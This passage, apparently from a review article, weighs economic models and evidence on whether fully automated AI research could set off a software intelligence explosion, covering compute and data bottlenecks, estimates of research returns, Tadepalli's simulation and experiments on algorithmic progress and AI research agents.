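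Any σ below 1, even 0.99, rules out an explosion that continues indefinitely but still allows a large burst of progress. Suppose λ and β are both 1, efficiency was tripling every year before automation, and unlimited AI labour then arrives at once. With a ceiling of 32, the percentage growth rate jumps to 32 times its old level, then halves with every doubling of efficiency. It returns to its old level after a 32-fold gain in efficiency, which takes about eleven months instead of the little over three years it would have taken at the old pace. With a ceiling of 4, the gain is fourfold and takes eight months instead of fifteen. Forecasting the first year therefore requires knowing more than the fact that σ is below 1; it requires an estimate of the ceiling.

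### Can researchers get more out of the same computers?

Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. Economists estimated them from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates of σ over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms redesign their production to use whatever has become plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could redesign their own research work in days or weeks.

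The usual estimates also count additional workers but not better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times as fast, which would already reach the ceiling implied by the manufacturing figure. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they show that people in the field don't think chips are the main limit on progress.

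Davidson's main argument is that abundant labour could get more out of a fixed set of chips. Researchers could test ideas on models a thousandth of full size, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. They could also design each experiment better, stop unpromising ones early and speed up all the code involved. Davidson therefore considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. The table supports part of his conclusion, that the exact value within this range hardly matters at first. With ten times the labour, the pace is 2.8 times today's if σ is 0.83 and 3.2 times if it is 1. With a thousand times the labour, though, the two paces differ by a factor of three.

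Better algorithms could also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of AI researchers, so *F* doubles whenever efficiency doubles. This removes the ceiling and leaves only the earlier condition, *r* > 1.

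A sceptic can answer that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Innovations can also fail at small scale but work at large scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step, for example, would probably have been a waste of time. Whitfill and Wu represent the number of near-frontier experiments as the ratio of experimental compute to the compute in a leading training run. Better algorithms increase the effective compute of both by the same factor, so the ratio does not change.

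Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck, in which no amount of extra staff could have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a moderate one, since companies were hiring quickly over the same period.

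He also expects researchers to learn from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a company's compute. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from tests a thousandth the size of the final run, they can run a thousand times as many. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind does not change the conditions for an explosion. The conditions would change only if researchers kept getting better at extrapolation, so that the fraction kept shrinking.

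Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, regard the matter as unsettled, because researchers can already extrapolate from very small models but nobody knows how well this works as the leading models grow. The limited data suggest that no software explosion is possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ were well above 1 when they counted raw compute and near zero when they counted near-frontier experiments.

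Davidson very tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines a software explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year, without new hardware. In a post that leans towards strong bottlenecks, Epoch AI still estimates about a 15 per cent chance of software progress on that scale in a year, which is within Davidson's range.

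### Is today's balance of people and chips special?

A reader of Davidson's note raised a more basic problem in the comments. The formula sets both inputs to 1 at today's levels and measures every speed-up from there, so it treats the current mix of people and chips as a natural starting point. In a world with today's computers but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than normal, someone could set Bob's labour to 1, choose a low σ, and calculate that even billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about four times as fast. But real companies are far more than four times as fast as Bob. The formula is symmetrical, so a company with today's staff and a single abacus could likewise calculate that modern chips would hardly help.

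Past growth in compute and labour supports the same conclusion. The commenter estimated that over thirteen years, compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and the labour devoted to frontier research by three or four. If σ were well below 1, labour should have become the scarce input long ago, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, which they plainly aren't.

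Davidson found this argument compelling against the version with raw compute, and moved further towards a σ above 0.83. He thought it was weaker against the version with near-frontier experiments, because the number of these experiments has not grown by factors of ten. He also defended his starting point by arguing that neither more researchers nor more compute can be close to useless, since companies pay very high salaries for good researchers and those researchers keep asking for more compute.

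The commenter's other case, which applies to both versions, was a company with OpenAI's computers whose staff thought ten times slower and were no better than OpenAI's median technical employee. If that company would make progress ten times more slowly, it would be odd for the benefits of speed and talent to run out at exactly the level of today's researchers. Davidson called this probably the best argument against the near-frontier version, although a sceptic could reply that the slow company would just have more chips than it could use. The argument makes a ceiling of 4 or 5 hard to defend, but it doesn't help decide between a ceiling of 100, which would mean a burst of progress, and no ceiling, which would mean a lasting acceleration.

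### When some research tasks still need people

Human work can also be the limit, for instance if AI agents run experiments well but are bad at judging which ones are worth running. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this by dividing AI research into tasks AI can do and tasks only people can do. The Jones equation, by contrast, treats all labour as one quantity. Taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

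In Tadepalli's model, progress in AI technology raises both capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is the amount of work that each unit of compute yields on those tasks. The number of people and the stock of inference compute that runs the AI researchers stay fixed. Tadepalli assumes that σ, which measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another, is below 1.

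Suppose efficiency improves without limit, but AI can still do only 90 per cent of the tasks. People can then concentrate on the other 10 per cent, which raises research capacity up to a ceiling of *L*/(1 − *a*)^(1/(1−σ)). Here *L* is what people could achieve unaided, *a* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times *L*. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, growth eventually slows under a fixed ceiling.

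Now suppose AI learns to do almost every task, but its efficiency does not improve. If the chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers and the company employs another 1,000 people, total capacity can't exceed 2,000 researchers, however the company divides the tasks. Learning new tasks lets the AI contribute to more of the research, but doesn't increase the total amount of work it can do.

An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress. If a 1 per cent rise in the level of AI technology increases output per unit of compute by η per cent and shrinks the share of human-only tasks by μ per cent, Tadepalli proves that an explosion occurs if and only if

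*λη > β* and *λμ > (1 − σ)β*

The first condition applies the *r* > 1 test to how efficiently AI runs, so each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double the supply of AI labour. The second applies the same test to the ceiling set by human work, which must also more than double. For example, with λ and β at 1 and σ at 0.5, each doubling of the technology level has to more than double the work that a chip can do and remove more than 29 per cent of the remaining human-only tasks. In the long run the weaker of the two determines the pace of growth, so a surplus in one can't compensate for a shortfall in the other. Tadepalli's calibration suggests that efficiency is more likely to fall short.

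This result relaxes the first premise of the intelligence-explosion argument. AI does not have to match the best researchers at everything, because in this model progress can explode even though people always keep some tasks. However, the share of tasks left to people has to keep shrinking at a steady proportional rate. If AI could never do 1 per cent of the tasks, the formula would cap research at 10,000 times the unaided human level with σ at 0.5, and at about 100 times with σ near zero. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold research back.

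Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute, so meeting both conditions would not be enough if experiments set the limit. The model also doesn't separately represent judgement better than that of the best human researchers, so it treats an AI that is superb at choosing research directions as one that does an ordinary job cheaply.

### Training data and real-world use

Data raises a similar problem, because past models learned from rapidly growing collections of text. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

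Some of the data that AI researchers would need may not exist yet. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the former GovAI researcher Tom Reed argues that developing AI takes many skills that people learn only by experience, from choosing research directions to running computing clusters the size of small cities. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, gathering enough data would take months and the first attempt would fail. He expects such frictions to stretch an AI takeoff over several more years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score), told Transformer that the shortage of human experts severely limits this work.

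Sceptics also point to self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop because they have to learn partly on real roads, where safety concerns limit how fast each round of learning can go. By contrast, the game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself.

Forethought replies by separating the quantity, quality and coverage of data. It does not expect quantity to limit a software explosion, because software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and data, and researchers can reuse data across experiments.

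The quality of training data is a harder problem. Companies now improve it by filtering human work, paying experts for demonstrations and turning existing software into practice tasks. Once AI surpasses the experts, it has to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought accepts that this would slow progress but argues that it would slow every step about equally. Two successive steps that would have taken four months and one month might instead take six months and six weeks, so the second would still be much quicker.

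In the Jones equation, a constant delay of this kind lowers δ, the productivity of each researcher, without changing β. But if good data becomes steadily harder to make as AI moves further beyond human work, the delay grows from step to step, which has the same effect as a higher β and could end the acceleration. Forethought's argument for a constant delay is plausible, but it concerns a situation that no one has observed.

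Coverage means having examples of all the relevant skills. AI systems learned today's methods from millions of human-written explanations and a vast amount of code. If they invented a replacement for the transformer, the design behind current language models, no such material would exist for it, and they might be worse at using it than at using the transformer. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". AI could make up for the missing material by writing large numbers of worked examples, or by learning from fewer of them. Forethought would be surprised if all these data problems together more than doubled the length of a software explosion.

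Forethought expects AI researchers to find a method that learns real-world work from about as little data as a person needs. The AlphaZero method learned both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess transfers badly to Go. With a method that needs so little data, 1,000 people recording their work for four months would supply more than 300 years of experience in an occupation. Companies might refuse to share their records, which Forethought treats as a larger uncertainty than the time needed to collect them.

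A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that efficient learning is possible but not how soon automated researchers would discover a comparable method. Reed doubts that they would be good at finding new paradigms. Forethought agrees that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, which narrows the disagreement. Once AI research is automated, it has an advantage over fields such as biology, because AI agents can test a change to their own software and quickly measure the result.

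Data may also distort the evidence about *r*. Epoch AI argues that much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data. If human experts made those improvements, past progress is a poor guide to what AI could do without their help.

### What growth in compute changes

All these models hold the number of chips fixed, although companies keep buying more. Epoch AI therefore calls fixed compute a conservative assumption. It understates the speed of progress, but steady growth in compute does not make an explosion any more likely.

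Effective compute is physical compute, *C*, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, *A*, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. If the number of chips grows by the same percentage each year, it adds a constant to that sum. Effective compute then grows faster than it would with a fixed number of chips, but its growth rate rises only if the growth rate of efficiency does, which depends on the same conditions as before.

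More chips also run more AI researchers, and this extra effort sustains efficiency growth that would otherwise fade. In the simple model with *L = CA* and *r* below 1, efficiency eventually grows at a steady *r*/(1 − *r*) times the growth rate of compute, though progress may speed up until it reaches that rate. If *r* is 0.8 and compute doubles every year, efficiency eventually doubles every three months. If near-frontier experiments are a strict bottleneck and their number grows only as fast as compute, efficiency grows at *r* times the growth rate of compute. With the same numbers, it then doubles about every fifteen months.

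Compute may have contributed to past progress in another way, since some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a software-only explosion is less likely if the most important advances are of this kind. Forethought agrees that this dependence on large training runs could very plausibly block one. If algorithms improved only half as fast with training compute held constant, *r* would be half the estimated value.

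Growth in compute can help cause an explosion only if that growth itself accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could happen if better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for chips and data that improve AI further. In their model, progress accelerates if the strengths of the software loop and these economic loops sum to more than 1. A software loop too weak to cause an explosion alone could therefore still contribute to a wider acceleration, although Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly.

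## Estimates from past rates of AI progress

Whether better software can keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips depends first on *r*, the returns to software research. No company has fully automated its research, so nobody can directly measure *r* for research done by AI. The available estimates come from years in which people did nearly all the work, and they assume research effort has the same effect whether it comes from people or AI.

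### How researchers estimate *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort, and both are hard to observe. They usually measure efficiency by fixing a score on some test and working out how much less computation newer systems need to reach it. Cunningham and colleagues compare this method to how economists measure productivity, because it attributes any improvement that growth in training compute can't explain to better algorithms. Most studies measure research effort by counting employees. Cunningham and colleagues would rather average the growth of staff, experimental compute and inference compute, weighting each by its share of research spending, but they found no data on how much AI companies spend on inference for research.

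Tadepalli lists the published values. The lowest is for computer chess, from *Estimating idea production* (2024) by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden based their estimate on computer vision in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Ho and Whitfill made one estimate for vision and another for language models. Eth and Davidson drew on several areas of machine learning and computer science, and Tadepalli gives only a range for their result.

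| Source | What it covers | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none | 1–4 |

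Four of the six ranges extend below 1, and the other two start at 1 or just above it. The estimates are therefore compatible with either a fizzle or an explosion, though most of the central values point towards an explosion.

### Why the values differ

Some of the spread probably reflects real differences between fields. Programmers have worked on chess for decades, so good ideas may be scarcer there than in language modelling.

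What counts as research effort matters at least as much. In Tadepalli's central estimate, efficiency doubles about every nine months and the staff of leading AI companies doubles a little less often, which gives an *r* of 1.07. But research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew by only about 23 per cent a year, and using that rate instead would give an *r* of about 4.4. If experimental compute also counts as research effort, with two-thirds of the weight, effort doubles about every seven months and *r* falls to 0.8. All three calculations use the same measured progress in software. None of these ways of counting is obviously wrong, because a leading company draws on research done elsewhere as well as its own, and its researchers can't do much without chips.

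The growth of efficiency is just as uncertain. Tadepalli averages four estimates and gives half the weight to one based on the falling price of running open-weight models, which anyone can download. Adjusted for better hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. This estimate is the most relevant to the feedback loop, because the cost of running a model determines how many AI researchers a company can have. However, it covers few models and only about a year and a half.

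The other three estimates concern training and share the remaining weight equally. The computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. For image recognition, it halved every nine months. The last estimate, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, includes only improvements that help equally at every scale of training, and these made training just 2.6 times as efficient in eleven years. Using Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, the four estimates would individually give values for *r* of about 1.4, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.1.

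The outlier matters because a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. As long as *T* exceeds *A*, each improvement in *A* raises capability in proportion, and the usual measurements show algorithmic progress. If compute stops growing, capability can never exceed *T*², however good the algorithms become.

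Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that companies may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they were planning such runs. If compute were fixed, researchers would have reason to look for a different kind of improvement, and might find it. Past data can't show whether they would, because leading companies never stopped adding compute. Eth and Davidson's best guess is that with hardware held fixed, *r* would be half the values in their historical range. Halving would take even the estimate for language models from 1.89 to just below 1.

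### Staff and compute at four AI companies

A lasting explosion also depends on σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from AI companies' past choices. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, and computing prices from what cloud providers charge to rent chips. For wages, they used financial statements where they could and filled the gaps with job advertisements and salary websites.

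The method relies on relative prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee as compute gets cheaper relative to wages. A stronger response implies a higher σ.

In the first version, the two inputs are labour and raw research compute, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, a 10 per cent rise in wages relative to computing prices goes with about 28 per cent more research compute per employee. The two inputs look like strong substitutes because, as compute got much cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of spending.

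The second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Computing became cheaper, but the leading models grew so fast that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. Wages still fell as a share of spending, but this now supports the opposite conclusion, because companies were spending relatively more on the input whose price had risen most, as they would if researchers could not replace experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

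The same spending patterns thus support opposite conclusions, depending on whether an experiment is defined as a fixed amount of computation or a fixed fraction of a leading training run. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which definition is right, but one result counts against the first. If raw compute were the correct measure, including the size of training runs in the analysis should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely.

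The second version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs they are trying to compare, never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the real ratio changed. The 2024 figure is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs.

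The study is a poor basis for confidence in either direction because it had so few observations and because prices and training runs both followed strong trends. Quoting only one of its two numbers leaves out its main finding.

### Tadepalli's simulation

Tadepalli's model, in which AI must become both cheaper to run and able to do more kinds of research task, needs an estimate of how fast the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking, as well as an estimate of *r*. No public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Tadepalli's model assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.

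Tadepalli next estimates how much research work consists of long tasks by fitting a curve to the times that skilled people needed for the tasks in METR's tests. On this curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to compute.

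These figures imply that each doubling of research effort doubles the ceiling set by human work 3.45 times, and anything more than once is enough. The curve relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Still, with the lowest slope Tadepalli considers, the result would be about 1.4 if nothing else changed. Progress in making AI cheaper to run looks like the tighter constraint, since its central value is 1.07.

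To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with six inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

- Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws, which in this model means a software intelligence explosion.
- AI gained new abilities fast enough but did not become cheaper fast enough in 37 per cent.
- The reverse happened in 7 per cent, and both conditions failed in the remaining 7 per cent.

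Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of draws. It was also the main source of uncertainty in the outcome. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the variance, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 per cent. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

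Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as even odds of an intelligence explosion. The figure is a share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable choices would change it. For example, leaving out Gundlach and colleagues' very low estimate and giving its weight to the other two training estimates would raise the central *r* from 1.07 to about 1.24. Any wide range centred near the threshold will put about half the draws on each side, so a result close to 50 per cent mostly reflects how uncertain *r* is.

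The simulation also does not account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong, for instance because it leaves out experimental compute. Its data cover different periods, with staff growth measured largely since late 2022 and running costs only from April 2024 to November 2025. The finding that efficiency is the tighter condition is more robust, because it depends only on which number is lower, not on whether either exceeds 1.

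### How much more productive must each new model make researchers?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a small improvement in AI would have to raise research productivity for progress to keep accelerating unaided. A company could observe that productivity gain. They measure improvement in AI in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall measure of what models can do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, are one point apart.

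They estimate that progress accelerates only if each additional point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. At that value, progress accelerates only if each doubling of efficiency more than doubles research effort. Past models suggest that a doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, and a gain of about 15 per cent per point, compounded over 4.5 points, roughly doubles research effort.

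Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain over the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Studies from the beginning of the period did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, so a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. Research productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

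Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. It describes how much faster people work, and people's work is only part of what research requires. The figure also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the calculation doesn't use that model's place on the index. These points suggest that the true gain was below 9 per cent.

The threshold is no more certain, because it depends on *r*. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how fast efficiency grows, and each implies a different threshold if research effort triples every year and the other inputs stay the same.

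| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training at small scale | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training at the largest scale | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.10 | 7% |

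With the last estimate, a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. Research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If efficiency gains have not sped up to match, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher.

An average over 16 points also hides any trend, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold improvement had come in the last eight points, the recent gain would be about 17 per cent per point, above the threshold. The calculation is therefore reasonable evidence that, on average, the loop has been too weak to sustain itself since early 2025, but it is weak evidence about the loop at the end of 2026.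 In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Naam's case for diminishing returns

Using the same model, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

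Disagreement about how much AI helps researchers today could explain most of that gap. If the model's other numbers stay the same, a loop five to ten times too weak means that 16 points of progress made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times. That range is plausible, since technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak. People tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, so Naam's estimate may well be closer to the truth for the period it describes.

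*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises the main points of Naam's other evidence. Data from OpenAI show AI automating only short stretches of the research process. Each increase in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computers and money. Naam also sees no sign yet that progress is accelerating.

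The two arguments about diminishing returns depend on the choice of axes. Each doubling of effective compute adds roughly the same number of points to the Epoch index, so a chart of points against spending flattens out. If the same points are plotted against the logarithm of spending, they form a nearly straight line. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index. On that definition the same data curve sharply upwards, because capability grows about as the 6.5th power of compute. Their test for acceleration gives the same result on any of these scales, since it measures only how much research effort rises when efficiency does. The dependence on axes therefore weakens Naam's appeal to diminishing returns but does not affect the estimate of five to ten.

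Rising costs are also compatible with an explosion, since costs rise in the Jones equation even when *r* is well above 1. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose November 2026 analysis Smith also describes, found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find, but it doesn't rule one out.

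Naam's claim that there is no acceleration is now the most open to challenge. Garicano and Imas disagree with it, and METR's November study of Anthropic contradicts it, attributing most of a recent acceleration there to AI. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and expects very rapid progress even without an intelligence explosion.

### From human research to automated research

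All these estimates assume that research by machines will follow the same pattern as research by humans. Cunningham and colleagues make this explicit by combining people, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort, and assuming that each unit of it runs into diminishing returns in the same way. Machines could easily be different. A million copies of one model might all produce the same idea, and so duplicate more work than a million people would, which would lower *r*. They might also share results instantly and never repeat a failed experiment, which would raise *r*.

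Tadepalli's calibration doesn't cover full automation. If an AI with better judgement than any human researcher could lead to discoveries that no amount of ordinary work would reach, past returns to hiring more staff would be a poor guide to its effect on progress.

A trend fitted to AI's early contributions to mathematics would have badly underestimated the later ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, points out that AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because in both, AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times. However, companies were adding compute throughout those years, so the example doesn't show that better software alone could have produced the same progress.

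Historical data also can't show how much of the progress the researchers caused. Staff, compute and efficiency all grew together, and dividing one growth rate by another gives the same *r* whether the improvements came from the extra staff or mostly from the extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and experimental compute to their research teams and compare the results. That would be expensive, so they also propose using AI agents in place of the extra staff. Their cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

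## Experiments on algorithms and AI research agents

An experiment, unlike the historical record, can change one input to AI research while holding the others fixed. Researchers have done this for past algorithms and for AI agents that carry out research, but less successfully for programmers who work with AI.

### How much past algorithms gained from scale

One widely used estimate is that better algorithms made the initial training of language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for that figure by removing the improvements from small transformers one at a time and measuring how much compute each altered model needed to reach the same accuracy.

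Most of these changes altered efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they should have made a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM (the kind of network many language models used before the transformer), but the measured difference was only 7.9 times. Published estimates for improvements the team did not test, such as better training data, bring the total gain to about 76-fold, which still leaves a gap of nearly 300-fold.

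To look for the missing gains, the team trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, or weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low standard of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent algorithm, meaning that its advantage grows with the size of the training run. The smaller improvements were less dependent on scale, as a transformer with older components lagged behind a modern one by roughly the same factor at every size.

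Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the much larger training runs of 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The gains from the transformer and the better balance both depend on scale, and together they make up 88 per cent of the total, measured logarithmically. The transformer dates from 2017, but its measured advantage kept growing because developers trained with about four times as much compute each year. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new algorithms may therefore have come from using one old algorithm in ever larger training runs.

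The same figures suggest that if compute had stayed fixed at the 2023 level throughout, the transformer would have brought a gain of about 350-fold, and everything else in the table about tenfold. A software intelligence explosion would happen without growth in training compute, so it would need either new inventions as important as the transformer or a very large number of small ones.

A 76-fold gain over eleven years works out to about 1.5 times a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues take from this work for small training runs. They put the rate for the largest runs at 2.5 times a year, while the extrapolated 3,360-fold gain works out to about 2.1. These rates also depend on which design is used for comparison. If developers train the same modern design with more compute each year, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, but its advantage over a plain transformer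 stays at a factor of two.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and fewer than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, but the study draws conclusions about runs of up to 10²³. Across that range, a small error in the slope leads to a large error in the result. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs at larger sizes. The study stops at 2023, before companies relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and it took its figure for the effect of better data from other work. Epoch AI thinks much progress comes from data, and notes in support that models kept improving in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

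The study also counts arithmetic operations, so it leaves out methods that make a chip perform the same operations faster. These methods matter for self-improvement because they let a company do more with the chips it has. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Progress at small scale therefore looks much faster when measured in training time than in operations.

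### Do small experiments find what works at large scale?

Scale-dependence also means that researchers with a fixed stock of chips may overlook ideas that help only in large runs. Henry Josephson reports in a guest article for Epoch AI that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how far many small experiments could replace a few large ones.

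But the experiments on LSTMs and transformers also give some reason for optimism about small-scale research. The minor improvements helped about equally at every size tested, so a similar gain found on a tiny model has a good chance of holding on a larger one. The transformer's steeper trend was already visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so a team with little compute could have spotted it by comparing the slopes across several small sizes. This would not work for an algorithm whose advantage appears only above some threshold size, and nobody knows how common such algorithms are.

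Researchers might also find more algorithms suited to small runs if they had reason to look for them. Cunningham and colleagues note that academic laboratories, which have few chips, already look for such algorithms to some extent.

### AI agents against human experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI agents are better than people at choosing experiments and interpreting the results, a skill the paper calls experimental taste. Its eight research tasks included selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Each participant could use 40 hours of computing on a single NVIDIA H100, an AI chip, within a 120-hour period. Participants described the experiments they wanted, and the same AI coding agent wrote and ran the code for everyone, so programming skill did not affect the comparison.

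Twenty-four experts with recent experience at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford took part. The best expert attempt at each task was the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, matched those scores with 2.3 times less computing time, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the computing-time advantage is 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be slight.

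This is direct evidence that better judgement can make up for some shortage of compute, which matters for the argument about ceilings on software progress. But Jaffe and Sherburn measured time on one chip, and a researcher who needs half the time would not necessarily manage with half the hardware. They also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. A researcher whose experiments each take weeks gets far fewer chances to learn from them.

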